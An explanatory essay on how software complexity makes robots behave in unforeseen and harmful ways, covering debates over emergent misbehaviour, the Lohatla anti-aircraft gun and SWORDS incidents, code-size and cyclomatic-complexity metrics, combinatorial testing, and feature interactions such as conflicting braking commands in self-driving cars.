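# Unintended and harmful behaviour caused by software complexity in robots

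## The claim that complex robots do things nobody programmed

A robot is a powered machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on the physical world. Examples include factory arms, self-driving cars, drones and planetary rovers. Software makes the robot's decisions, and as engineers add functions, it can grow until no one person can read all of it or test it in every circumstance. The robot may then move, stop or hit something in a way that its designers neither intended nor foresaw. Some engineers call such behaviour emergent and treat it as a distinct product of complexity, while others attribute it to ordinary mistakes that nobody has found yet.

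*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), one of the first studies of the risks of military robots, calls it a "common misconception" that robots will do only what people have programmed them to do. The study was written for the US Office of Naval Research.

Taken literally, the belief that robots do only what they are programmed to do is true. Hardware faults aside, a processor carries out the instructions it holds, and the same instructions with the same inputs at the same times give the same result. The question worth arguing about is whether the people who wrote the instructions could have predicted what the robot would do.

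### What a robot's software does

In *Pandora's Box*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Shay (2010) divides a robot into sensors, a processor and actuators. The sensors may be cameras, lasers, microphones or a satellite positioning receiver. The actuators are the moving parts, such as wheels, an arm or a claw. Perception software turns raw sensor readings into a description of the world, such as "there is a wall one foot ahead". Planning software chooses an action based on that description and the robot's task. Control software turns the chosen action into motor commands, many times a second.

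Some robots act without planning. In 1950 the physiologist W. Grey Walter built wheeled "tortoises" whose light sensors and bumpers drove the motors directly. Shakey, which researchers at Stanford built in 1969, had a planning program between its sensors and its motors, an arrangement engineers came to call sense-plan-act. The weakness of this arrangement is speed, because making a new plan takes too long when the robot is about to hit a wall.

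According to Lin and colleagues, most robots in 2008 therefore used a three-level architecture. The lowest level is reflexive and reacts almost instantly to a sensor reading. The highest, the deliberative level, handles planning, learning, navigation and dealings with people. A supervisory level in the middle translates plans into commands that the reflexes can execute, and oversees them. With this design, more than one piece of software can command the same wheels. In a delivery robot, the deliberative level might choose a route through a building, the supervisory level might turn it into "follow this corridor at walking pace", and the reflexive level would cut the motors when a bumper touched something.

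Even a simple feature can surprise an operator. Shay describes a remotely driven robot with an obstacle-avoidance feature that stops the motor four inches from a wall. The operator can back the robot away but cannot drive it any closer. The robot would seem to have stopped obeying commands to an operator who didn't know about the feature, although a programmer had specified this behaviour.

### Three arguments in two paragraphs

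Lin and colleagues' case against the "misconception" takes up two paragraphs of a long report, and it contains three arguments of very different strength.

One argument for this claim is based on the size of modern programs. A single person could once write and understand a whole program, but teams now write millions of lines, and no member of the team knows all of them. On this argument, no individual can therefore predict the effect of a given command with absolute certainty. But no branch of engineering offers absolute certainty, and programmers normally predict what a colleague's code will do from a description of it rather than by reading it. If the descriptions are accurate and complete, nobody needs to know the whole program, and not knowing it does harm only where the descriptions leave something out.

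Lin and colleagues' case therefore depends on their next point, that portions of a large program may interact in unexpected and untested ways. This is a much better argument. A description of one part rarely covers how it will behave alongside all the others, and a team that tests the parts separately will not find out. But Lin and colleagues weaken the point by adding that behaviours may arise "out of sheer complexity". They cite two books by the futurist Ray Kurzweil for this, but name no robot that behaved this way and no mechanism.

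The remaining argument is about robots that learn from experience. Lin and colleagues think designers cannot predict what such a robot will learn, because if they could, they would program the behaviour directly. The argument has some merit but proves less than it seems to, because people can often recognise a good response without being able to write a rule that produces it. Someone who trains a robot to walk knows what walking looks like, but cannot predict which motor commands a learned controller (a neural network that chooses the robot's actions after training on data or by trial and error) will issue on ground unlike any in its training. How much harm those commands can do depends on what else limits the robot's movements.

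These arguments also call for different remedies. More reading and better tests would help with code that people wrote, but much less with a learned controller, which has no written rules to read. Lin and colleagues combined the two arguments under the heading of unpredictability. They later drew on this idea in their list of risk factors and in what they call the first-generation problem, that nobody will know what errors such robots make until the robots have made them.

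### Does "emergent" mean more than "unexplained"?

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that is not written in any component and that nobody predicts from the components one by one. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, analysed the idea in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a talk he was giving by 2013. He starts with the standard example of a gas, which has a temperature although its atoms have only velocities. Properties of the whole that follow straightforwardly from those of the parts are called "resultant", and nobody finds them mysterious.

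Emergence has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, the behaviour of the whole affects the parts, as when a flock flows round an obstruction and each bird responds to its neighbours. It is then unclear whether anyone could compute the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts. In the weak sense, someone could compute it, but only by simulating the entire system, because no accurate description of the system is simpler than the system itself.

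Strong emergence hardly applies to robot software. Engineers who have the code and a full record of the sensor readings and timing can in principle replay what the software did, without needing an additional higher-level cause to explain it. Weak emergence is the serious candidate, but Rushby objects that it is "just a reflection of ignorance". Traffic jams seem emergent to anyone whose model contains only individual cars and their preferred speeds. The model produces jams once it includes the rule that a fast car in heavy traffic cannot overtake a slow one and has to brake. More refined models even produce phantom jams, which have no visible cause. On this view, a quality counts as emergent only until somebody explains it, when it becomes resultant.

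If he is right, whether a failure counts as emergent depends on the observer. An example from aviation supports this. In *Examples of Emergent Safety-Related Properties*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2022) gave the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of emergence. The airliner's MCAS software could move the tailplane to push the nose down. The hazard analysis assumed that if an MCAS fault caused the trim to run away, pilots could cut the power and wind the trim back by hand, but this is almost impossible when aerodynamic forces on the tail are strong. Ladkin added that people in the field had known of the phenomenon in the 1960s and that newer generations seemed to have overlooked it.

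Some years earlier, at the 2006 EuroSys conference, Jeffrey Mogul had argued in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex, interconnected and widely distributed. He concluded that engineers needed tools to anticipate, detect, diagnose and mitigate it, as well as research into its causes. His examples included London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed as pedestrians crossed it, and the Ethernet capture effect in computer networks. He wanted researchers to classify the misbehaviours and their typical causes, much as doctors classify diseases.

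Some Brown University students who reviewed Mogul's paper for a course were unconvinced, with good reason. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, granted that ants and drivers produce patterns none of them intends, since each acts without a view of the whole. But Gomez argued that a software architect usually has that view, so failing to predict the system's behaviour is "not conceptually different from just building a buggy system". Another student, James Tavares, expected the category to shrink as programmers learned from past failures. Several students pointed out that Mogul offered anecdotes and no measurements.

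Lin and colleagues deny Gomez's premise that somebody has a view of the whole system. Such a person is easy to find for a small program but much harder to find for a robot whose scanner, planner and motor controller come from three suppliers. This difficulty does not make emergence a special kind of cause, and Rushby's view that emergent failures are probably just unexpected ones still seems correct. But it does give Mogul's category a practical use, because an engineer who is told there is a "bug" will look for a faulty line, and in some failures every component does what its specification requires. Rushby similarly suggests that in sufficiently complicated settings it may be useful to treat such failures as different in kind.

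### How correct parts make a faulty whole

Rushby's most useful contribution is to explain how a design can still fail after engineers have verified every component, assembled them, and verified that it has the properties they asked for.

One way is through an unanticipated interaction. Let A, B and C be components and let P and Q be properties that the engineers want. The sign ∥ means "running together with", ⊢ means "guarantees", and ⊬ means "does not guarantee". Then all three of these lines can be true:

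A ∥ B ⊢ P

A ∥ C ⊢ Q

A ∥ B ∥ C ⊬ P

A hypothetical warehouse robot has a controller that drives and brakes the wheels, a laser scanner that triggers a stop when a person comes within 1.5 metres, and a lifting arm. At 2 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot stops in 1 metre, so the controller and scanner together guarantee that it never runs into a person standing in its path. Braking that hard with a heavy box held high would tip the robot over, so the arm limits braking to 0.5 metres per second squared when it holds such a load. The controller and arm together guarantee that the robot stays upright. But when all three parts operate with the box raised, the robot needs 4 metres to stop. The scanner triggers a stop 1.5 metres from the person, and the robot hits them at about 1.6 metres per second. Every part has met its specification. The guarantee against collisions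 depended on an unwritten assumption that full braking is always available.

In Rushby's own version, the problem may also start when C fails and disrupts the interaction between A and B, even though both behave correctly. He says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

A system made of correct parts can also fail because nobody anticipated a requirement. The warehouse robot, with its braking repaired, stops faultlessly for a person but then stays put in front of a fire exit. A check would have exposed the problem if anyone had written down "never block an exit". Such requirements are easy to miss because they often involve concepts that apply only to the whole machine. In an example Rushby takes from two other researchers, Black and Koopman, the safety goal of a self-driving car will mention collisions, but "collision" has no meaning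 for the brakes, the steering or the accelerator taken separately.

Testing the complete robot against the existing list of requirements has a fair chance of exposing the braking conflict, if somebody tries a stop with the arm loaded. It may never expose the blocked exit, because a robot that blocks an exit still meets every requirement on the list. Rushby traces both problems to ignorance of the requirements people will turn out to care about, of everything each component can do, or of how components affect one another. This explanation is clearly better than "sheer complexity", because an engineer can work to reduce each kind of ignorance.

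*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) draws a related distinction between deterministic and emergent harm. Deterministic harm has a traceable and usually reproducible chain of cause and effect, as when a sensor fails and the robot collides with something, a brake actuator overheats, or a software defect triggers a movement. Emergent harm results from the combined behaviour of robots and subsystems that may each be working as designed. Examples include warehouse robots that deadlock one another, delivery robots that alter pedestrian flow, and farm robots that raise yields while degrading life in the soil.

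The distinction is useful, but its labels are poorly chosen. A deadlock can be deterministic, in that the same robots with the same orders in the same aisles will jam again. The farm robots look like a case of a missing requirement, since someone specified yield but forgot to specify protecting the soil. Odinokov and Yavorskiy document no incident of emergent harm, so their paper cannot show how common it is. We can still ask of any accident whether some part failed to do what its specification required. If one did, the accident is a component fault, even when the part is software, and it tells us little about complexity.

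### Two early stories of rogue robots

Lin and colleagues cited real cases of military robots going wrong. Two became well known, but neither is strong evidence that complex robots do things nobody programmed.

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun with twin 35-millimetre barrels swung off its target during an exercise at Lohatla, in South Africa's Northern Cape, and killed nine soldiers. Lin and colleagues later called it a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon" that had malfunctioned. Within a day of the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, had described a wildly swinging computerised gun that sprayed hundreds of shells. The technology news site ITWeb then reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch. The suspicion came largely from Richard Young, who headed a defence electronics company that had worked on air-defence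 upgrades in the 1990s. Young had seen a gun go out of control in trials and could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. In the same article an army spokesman said the working assumption was a mechanical problem.

The defence minister's account to parliament was already hard to reconcile with the computer explanation. According to Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, the crews had set all eight guns to manual. In that mode a crew sights the gun and clamps the barrel in place, whereas the computerised safety boundaries are part of the electric mode. The gun at the right-hand end of the line had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it. When firing resumed, it swung fully left and fired 15 to 20 rounds down the line of guns in under a second.

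In January 2008 a board of inquiry found that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, according to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the board and the police both ruled out software. Young now alleged negligence instead, because end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc, seemed not to have been in place.

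So the gun had a broken mechanical part and perhaps lacked a safeguard. Lin and colleagues published eleven months after the finding but did not mention it. They wrote only that the cannon malfunctioned, but the same passage goes on to say that computer technology is especially prone to bugs because of its complexity, and a reader would naturally take the nine deaths as an example. Some doubt remains about the official version. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows that the inquiry's report was complete but still unpublished under a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, which left outsiders with a minister's summary.

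It is less clear what happened with SWORDS, a small tracked robot made by Foster-Miller and armed with a machine gun. The US Army sent three of them to Iraq in 2007. In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army's programme executive officer for ground forces, told *Popular Mechanics* that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". He also said that no robot had fired when it should not have, and that nobody was hurt. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) exaggerated this into a robot rebellion.

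Fahey and the manufacturer disputed this account in Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008). Fahey wrote that the robots were still deployed. Foster-Miller's spokeswoman, Cynthia Black, called the story an urban legend and said there had been exactly three uncommanded movements, all before a safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. The third happened during a test that left a robot running on a 45-degree hill for two and a half hours. When its motor began to overheat, the robot shut it off and slid back down the slope.

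Black had an obvious interest in this version being believed, and other accounts differ from it. National Defense reported that Army leaders, uneasy about safety, had confined the robots to fixed positions. Years later Magnuson, a columnist for that magazine, wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that a chassis had moved without a command at a demonstration shortly before deployment. That is hard to reconcile with three incidents that all came before the certification. Shay notes that the Army never said publicly what had happened. Lin and colleagues treated the case more carefully, giving both the early reports and the denials and adding that the full story had not come out.

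The affair would be weak evidence that complex robots do things nobody programmed, even if the worst version were true. A soldier aimed and fired the gun by remote control, and complexity isn't needed to explain a loose wire. The exception is the robot that slid down the hill. If Black's account is right, the overheating protection worked as its designers intended, but cutting the motor to protect it was the wrong response on a steep slope. This is a small example of Rushby's unanticipated requirement. It got less attention than anything else in the affair, and Gizmodo's retelling attributed the slide to a burnt-out motor.

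## How the size and structure of code outrun understanding and testing

Lin and colleagues based part of their argument on the size of modern programs. Engineers have measured code for half a century, so we can ask how large these programs are and whether their size makes them hard to predict.

NASA (2009) studied software complexity after a series of problems that its engineers attributed to spacecraft software. It defined complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify, which depends partly on the observer. An engineer trained in control theory can follow a steering program that baffles a colleague without that training. Engineers therefore cannot measure complexity directly from the code. They count something else, such as lines or decisions, and hope that the count tracks the difficulty.

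### Lines of code

Software size is easiest to measure in lines of code. By NASA's figures, the Mariner 6 probe of 1969 had 30 lines, the Viking Mars landers of 1975 had 5,000, and the two rovers that landed on Mars in 2004 had 555,000. The study put the growth at about ten times every ten years. The Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, launched in 2011 with well over 3 million lines, according to NASA's training course *Introduction to Software Engineering*. A million lines is about as long as forty novels, by the course's estimate.

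The tenfold rate is rough and depends on which missions are compared. Software grew a little under fivefold per decade between Viking and a Mars orbiter of 2005, but about seventeenfold per decade between the Galileo probe of 1989 and the 2004 rovers. Missions from the Goddard and Marshall centres and the Applied Physics Laboratory showed no growth trend. Goddard's engineers had expected this, because many of their missions resembled one another. NASA concluded that software grows mainly because missions become more ambitious. For example, a lander cannot wait for instructions from Earth while it descends to Mars, so its software has to make the decisions.

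Line counts from different sources are also hard to compare. The 2009 study lists 8,500 lines for the Apollo spacecraft, while the training course lists 40,000. The study also gives two figures for the F-22 fighter, 1.7 million lines on one page and 2.5 million on another. Some people count comments, purchased libraries and automatically generated code, and others leave them out. The study's figure of 100 million lines in a typical General Motors car by 2010 was a projection, and not all of that code was critical to the car's operation.

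NASA distinguished what a system must do from the incidental complexity that its builders add. Any delivery robot must detect pedestrians, but converting maps between two suppliers' formats is incidental complexity that a different choice of supplier would have avoided. Engineers can move a required function elsewhere but cannot eliminate it. When NASA teams left out a function or chose not to fix a defect, it was often because the operators had a workaround. Each workaround was small, but a mission could accumulate hundreds, and the operators had to remember them all.

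NASA estimated that an exceptionally good development process leaves as few as one defect per 10,000 lines of code, or 100 in a million lines. A very good process leaves about one per 1,000 lines, or 1,000 in a million. In a thought experiment, NASA then supposed that defects become ten times rarer with each step up in severity. Of the 1,000 defects, about 900 would then be benign, 90 of medium severity and 9 potentially fatal. Even the exceptionally good process would leave about one potentially fatal defect. This severity split was assumed, not measured, but the defect rates are enough reason for the maker of a robot with a million lines of code to assume that it will ship with faults.

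### Decisions and connections

A long program that does one thing after another is easier to follow than a short one full of branches. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, measures the branching. The engineer draws the program as a flow chart, counts the boxes (N) and the arrows between them (E), and calculates

E − N + 2

The warehouse robot of the previous section hit a person because it could not brake hard with a box raised. Suppose that its programmers add this routine, with speeds in metres per second and distances in metres:

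```
1   speed = 2.0
2   if load_raised:
3       speed = 1.0
4   if battery_low:
5       speed = speed / 2
6   if person_distance < 3.0:
7       speed = 0.5
8   if person_distance < 1.5:
9       speed = 0.0
10  set_wheels(speed)
```

Each line is a box, so N is 10. Nine arrows lead from one line to the next, and four more skip the indented lines when a condition is false, so E is 13. The complexity is 13 − 10 + 2 = 5, which is also one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions.

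NASA's *SWE-220*, a rule that dates from 2022, requires every safety-critical software component to have a cyclomatic complexity of 15 or lower. A project manager or technical authority can waive the limit after a review, but must give reasons. NASA argues for the rule on the grounds that a component's cyclomatic complexity sets the minimum number of tests for adequate coverage.

That minimum can be far below the number of possible routes through a program. The ten lines above score 5, which calls for five tests, but they have twelve possible routes. (There would be sixteen, but anyone closer than 1.5 metres is also closer than 3 metres.) A routine with fourteen independent decisions in a row would score 15 and pass, although it has 16,384 routes.

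The score also does not measure whether the decisions are right. A wrong distance in line 8 would not change it. Deleting lines 2 and 3 would improve it from 5 to 4, but with a box raised and a full battery, the robot would again run into a person, this time at 1 metre per second.

NASA tells programmers to split any component that exceeds the limit. The smaller pieces are easier to read and test, but they have to exchange information, and their individual scores do not count those exchanges. Engineers call this dependence between components coupling. The crudest way to measure it is to count the connections between pairs of components, which can number 45 among ten components and 780 among forty.

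Counting pairs of components doesn't measure how strongly they affect one another. The 2009 study gives examples in which the connection is physical and might not appear in the code. On some spacecraft, the antenna cannot point at Earth while the camera points at its target. Firing thrusters to turn the craft also nudges it off course, and the heaters have to be off during a burn or the power supply will trip. NASA also drew on Charles Perrow's 1984 study of accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Perrow thought systems were most accident-prone when their parts interact in unfamiliar ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one process follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. A car at motorway speed is tightly coupled, while a robot mower that can stop and wait for its owner is loosely coupled.

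### Counting combinations

A robot with forty features, each of which can be on or off, has 780 pairs of features, 9,880 triples, and 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible combinations of settings. A computer running 1,000 tests a second would take about 35 years to try every combination. A physical robot that needed a minute for each test would take about two million years.

Real tests can be slower still. On some NASA spacecraft, testers had to spend up to three hours taking the system through a simulated launch before each few-minute test, because nobody had designed the software with testing in mind.

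Testing every combination of settings is unnecessary if failures depend on only a few features at once. To look for evidence of this, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. No failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it, and most needed only one or two. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws behind 109 medical device recalls. The medical devices, which were already on sale, failed under simpler conditions than the NASA system, which was still in development, even though one might expect the faults that survive into finished products to be the obscure ones.

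Nine tests are enough to try every pair of the forty features in all four ways (both on, both off, and each on without the other). In the first test, every feature is off. Each feature is on in exactly five of the other eight tests, and no two features are on in the same five. This is possible because there are 56 ways to choose five tests out of eight. Any two features are on together in at least two tests, because five and five make ten and there are only eight tests. Since their sets of five differ, each feature is also on at least once without the other.

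Covering larger groups of features, or inputs with more values, takes more tests. Kuhn and colleagues considered a device with 20 inputs of 10 values each, which has 10²⁰ combinations, and estimated that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. Software can generate and run that many tests, but if each needed three hours of preparation, they would take nearly seven years of continuous work.

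A weakness of this evidence is that it includes only failures that somebody noticed and explained. The medical study began with 342 recalls, but more than two thirds of the reports contained too little detail to be useful. A fault that needs ten conditions at once would rarely cause a failure and would be hard to trace when it did, so the absence of such faults from the records is little evidence that they don't exist. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, still teaches the rule, but with the qualifications that all "or nearly all" failures involve one to six factors and that there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

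The rule is also harder to apply to robots because many of their inputs vary continuously, so testers have to divide them into ranges and try one value from each. Before its programmers added the new routine, the warehouse robot with a raised box could stop in time only at speeds up to about 1.2 metres per second. A tester who treated 1 to 2 metres per second as "normal speed" and tried 1.1 would have passed it.

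The order and timing of events also matter. Five events can happen in 120 different orders, and a test that includes all five tries only one of them. Kuhn and colleagues warned that their approach might work less well for real-time software, which makes up most of the software in a robot, although they thought it could help with parts of such a system. The system most like a robot in their evidence was the planning software that operated NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human intervention. Testing all pairs caught more than 80% of the planner's flaws in finding a workable plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

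The tester also has to know which factors to test. If the manufacturer's account is right, the SWORDS robot slid downhill because of just two conditions, a steep slope and an overheating motor. Testing every pair of factors would have exposed the problem, provided that the testers had included slope. For a learned controller that works from camera images, it is hard to say what the factors are.

### When is a design too complex to approve?

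The US Federal Aviation Administration asked the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University when a regulator should turn down a design because nobody could check it properly. In *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance* (2017), Sheard, Konrad and colleagues first tried measuring size, by lines of code and number of components, but could not establish a clear link with safety. They decided instead to measure how much work it takes to show that an aircraft's electronics are safe.

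This work produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sheard and colleagues reasoned that every way for an error to pass from one component to another needs its own piece of argument. Their measure, error propagation complexity, counts these ways:

complexity = sum of (F × R) over all modes, components and exits

A mode is a phase of operation, such as take-off or landing. An exit is any point where an error can leave a component. F is the number of kinds of failure that can leave by that exit, and R is the number of other components those failures can reach.

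*Measuring Complexity for System Safety Assurance* (2017), a presentation by the same team, works through a small motor system with one mode. Three kinds of error can enter from the environment. Four can pass from the controller to a data bus, three from the bus to the actuator, three from the actuator to the motor, and three from the motor back to the environment. Each component has one exit leading to one other component, so R is always 1 and the total is 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16.

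Deciding what total is too high was harder. One of the team timed their own reading of the safety cases for two versions of the motor system to get a fast review rate, and the team took a slow rate from typical speeds for inspecting program code. They applied both rates to an invented avionics system and estimated that 1,000 units of complexity would take between 2.4 and 7.8 staff-years to review. The regulator had spent about 100 staff-years on the Boeing 787, and the team assumed that half went on electronics. Fifty staff-years would cover about 6,400 units at the slow rate and 21,000 at the fast one. Sheard and colleagues therefore suggested treating designs below 6,400 as assurable, those above 21,000 as too complex, and those in between as borderline.

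The team was right to tell readers to treat these limits very cautiously. The limits rest on one person's reading speed and a made-up aircraft system, and they would double if the regulator hired twice as many reviewers. The team also assumed that aircraft then in service were safe, which the 737 MAX crashes soon disproved.

I find the count itself more persuasive than the limits, but it has two serious gaps.

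When engineers redesigned the motor system more simply, its score fell by only about 6%, although the original took two to three times as much effort to review. The formula follows failures from one component to the next, so it also leaves out harm that arises when every component works properly, such as the warehouse robot's braking conflict.

### Code that AI writes

AI agents now write and repair software with little human help, but robot software is hard for them because its behaviour depends on timing and hardware. *Robo-SWE* (Haratian, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 236 real problems from 28 public robotics projects. Each agent received the original problem report and the code from before the developers' fix. The researchers then ran the developers' tests, which the agent had not seen, on the agent's solution.

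The most successful model, Claude Opus 5.5, resolved 56.5% of the problems. None of the five main set-ups averaged above 51% on the problems from ROS 2, a widely used set of building blocks for robot software. All five failed on 81 problems in every run, although the developers' own repairs were mostly small, with a median of 30 changed lines. The scores could be too low, because some tests may reject a valid repair, or too high, because passing the tests does not guarantee that a robot will behave properly.

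*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a small industrial trial. Four engineers programmed factory robots with and without an agent, on two days eight weeks apart. The agent made them more productive only when they had to write many nearly identical movements. Results were better on the second day, after the engineers had gained practice and the researchers had reconfigured the agent. Because the customers' code was confidential, the company had to run an open-weight model on its own server, and this model was much weaker than the best available in 2026.

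In general software, AI-written code appears to be no more faulty than code written by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted changes by agents with the same number by people, all in Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as people's, or less likely. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that on several measures quality differed more from one agent to another than between agents and people.

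None of these studies measures how much robot code AI now writes, or whether robots behave worse because of it. If agents make it easier to produce more code and the number of faults per line stays the same, robots will contain more faults, in code that perhaps no person has read closely. But an agent can also search through far more code than an engineer has time to read, which partly weakens Lin and colleagues' argument about code size.

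AI can also make a program both shorter and harder to understand. According to Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02*, a single neural network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code in the company's humanoid robot. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that the old code handled balance and coordination, that the new network has 10 million parameters, and that the company gave no error rates. The robot became much simpler by line count, but it may well have become more complex by NASA's definition, because an engineer cannot read a parameter the way they can read a line of code.

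### Does more code mean more harm?

A common objection to complexity metrics is that they mostly track size, because longer programs have more decisions and connections. NASA maintains that functions with high cyclomatic complexity tend to have more defects even after allowing for size, but it concedes that studies vary and gives no figures, so the objection may be largely right about cyclomatic complexity. It applies less to error propagation complexity, which can differ between two designs with the same number of components.

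Whichever measure we use, a defect count does not show how many people were injured. Kuhn and colleagues recall that a single condition disabled the warship USS Yorktown, when a zero in one database field led to a division by zero and crashed the ship's network. NASA estimates that software has grown about a thousandfold since 1968, but work that engineers once thought complex has become routine as their methods improved, which would have been impossible if harm simply increased with size.

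Extra code can make a robot safer, as lines 2 and 3 of the speed routine do, although safety functions can also cause harm. But more code reliably brings more faults and more work for testers. Whether a fault hurts anyone depends on whether it can affect the motors, how much force they can apply, and whether anything else will stop them in time. A mistake in the ten lines that set the robot's speed could kill someone, even though a mistake in a thousand lines that draw a map on an operator's screen may do no damage.

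## Features that work alone and fail together

A feature is a unit of functionality that users or engineers can name, such as emergency braking or lane keeping. Dividing a robot's software into features lets separate teams or suppliers work on it at the same time. A feature interaction occurs when the presence of one feature changes the behaviour of another. Engineers intend many interactions, such as a car's pedestrian protection overriding its cruise control. The harmful ones are unplanned or badly planned.

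The problem first became well known in telephone exchanges. Call waiting plays a tone when a second caller rings during a conversation. Call forwarding can send that second caller to another number because the line is busy. Each feature works alone, but a subscriber with both has given the exchange incompatible instructions for the same call. Telecommunications engineers were holding international workshops on feature interaction by 1994, and researchers later found the same problem in internet applications and in the embedded software of machines. According to *Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features* (Juarez Dominguez, 2012), cars are especially exposed to it because suppliers develop features independently and the car maker then has to make them work together. The consequences can also be worse than a lost call, because a bad interaction can keep a car's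 brakes from being applied.

### Two commands for one brake

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical arrangement in a self-driving car. At every time step, each feature reads the sensors and works out its own commands for the brakes, throttle or steering. An integration component collects these commands and, if two features have sent different commands to the same actuator, uses a rule to select one.

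Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the car in front changes lane and reveals a broken-down van 40 metres ahead. Cruise control, which in this example follows only moving vehicles, commands the car to hold its speed. Emergency braking commands a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The distance the car needs to stop is

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 400 ÷ 16 = 25 metres

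Emergency braking on its own would therefore stop the car 15 metres short of the van. But the integration component goes down this list and applies the first rule whose condition is true:

```
1  if time_to_collision < 1.0:  use emergency braking
2  if cruise_control_on:        use cruise control
```

The time to collision, which is the distance divided by the speed, is 2 seconds when the van appears. Rule 1 doesn't apply yet, so cruise control holds the speed until the van is 20 metres away. The car then brakes as hard as it can and hits the van at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h).

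Raising the threshold to 1.5 seconds would prevent the crash on a dry road, because the car would start braking at 30 metres and stop with 5 metres to spare. On a wet road, where the car might manage only 5 metres per second squared, it would need 40 metres to stop and would hit the van at 10 metres per second. A threshold of 2 seconds would leave no margin in the wet, and one of 5 seconds would make the car brake violently for a van 100 metres away. Swapping the two rules would be the worst option, because emergency braking would never get control of the brakes while cruise control was on, and the car would hit the van at full speed.

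Neither feature has a fault in this example. The mistake is in two lines that belong to neither of them.

### Checking every state of a design

Juarez Dominguez looked for conflicts at the design stage and defined them by the actuators involved. In the simplest case, two features send different commands to the same actuator, as with the brakes above. Commands to different actuators can also conflict. For instance, opening the throttle while steering sharply could roll the car over. Conflicts can be immediate or develop over time. This definition is practical because people who know the vehicle have to specify which actuators conflict, but don't have to imagine every accident in advance.

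Juarez Dominguez then used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified model of the design can reach. If cruise control can be off or on and emergency braking can be idle or active, the pair has four combined states. The engineer states a property that should always hold, such as "no feature opens the throttle while another applies the brakes". If the program finds a state that breaks the property, it reports the steps that led there, called a counterexample. Real designs have far more states, and one design mistake can produce many counterexamples that differ only in detail. The method in the thesis therefore groups them, so that designers see one example of each kind of conflict. Juarez Dominguez tried it on seven driving features modelled for the purpose, including cruise control, collision avoidance and a feature that moves the car out of the way of emergency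 vehicles.

Model checking misses nothing within the model, but the model leaves a lot out. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues object that most such methods examine features only in pairs, omit the sensors and surroundings, and cannot handle the continuous mathematics of a moving car. A model checker could detect that cruise control and emergency braking send conflicting commands, but without distances and braking rates, it could not show whether a threshold of 1.5 seconds prevents the crash.

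A definition based on actuators can also miss features that affect each other through the physical world. *SHACR* (2026), a study of automated homes, describes conflicts in which a chain of physical effects connects two rules that have no direct link. It ranks these as the most serious kind, because a single chain can make the home unsafe, insecure and unreliable at once. A hospital robot could have the same problem if one feature mopped the floor and another, which shared no actuator with the first, calculated braking distances for a dry floor.

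### Searching for failures in a simulator

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested two versions of a self-driving system from IEE, a company in Luxembourg. Both had the same four features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection, and emergency braking for other objects. IEE's engineers had written different integration rules for each version to resolve the feature interactions they already knew about. Both versions were executable design models, which the researchers connected to a simulator of the car and its surroundings.

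Every test varied one scene, in which the car follows another towards a traffic sign while a pedestrian crosses the road. The researchers could change the starting positions and speeds of both cars, the pedestrian's position, speed and direction, the position of the sign, and the thickness of the fog. Because a single simulation could take a few minutes, they needed a way to tell whether a harmless test was close to a harmful one, so that they could steer the search towards harmful tests.

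Their solution was to score each test from 3 down to 0 for every combination of a branch in the integration rules and a safety requirement. The five requirements were to avoid pedestrians, avoid other cars, stop at stop signs, obey the speed limit and keep a safe distance. A score above 2 means the test has not reached the branch. Between 1 and 2, the test has reached it, but the rules have not yet replaced the responsible feature's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking. Between 0 and 1, the rules have replaced the command, but the car has not broken the requirement. A score of 0 means the car has broken the requirement.

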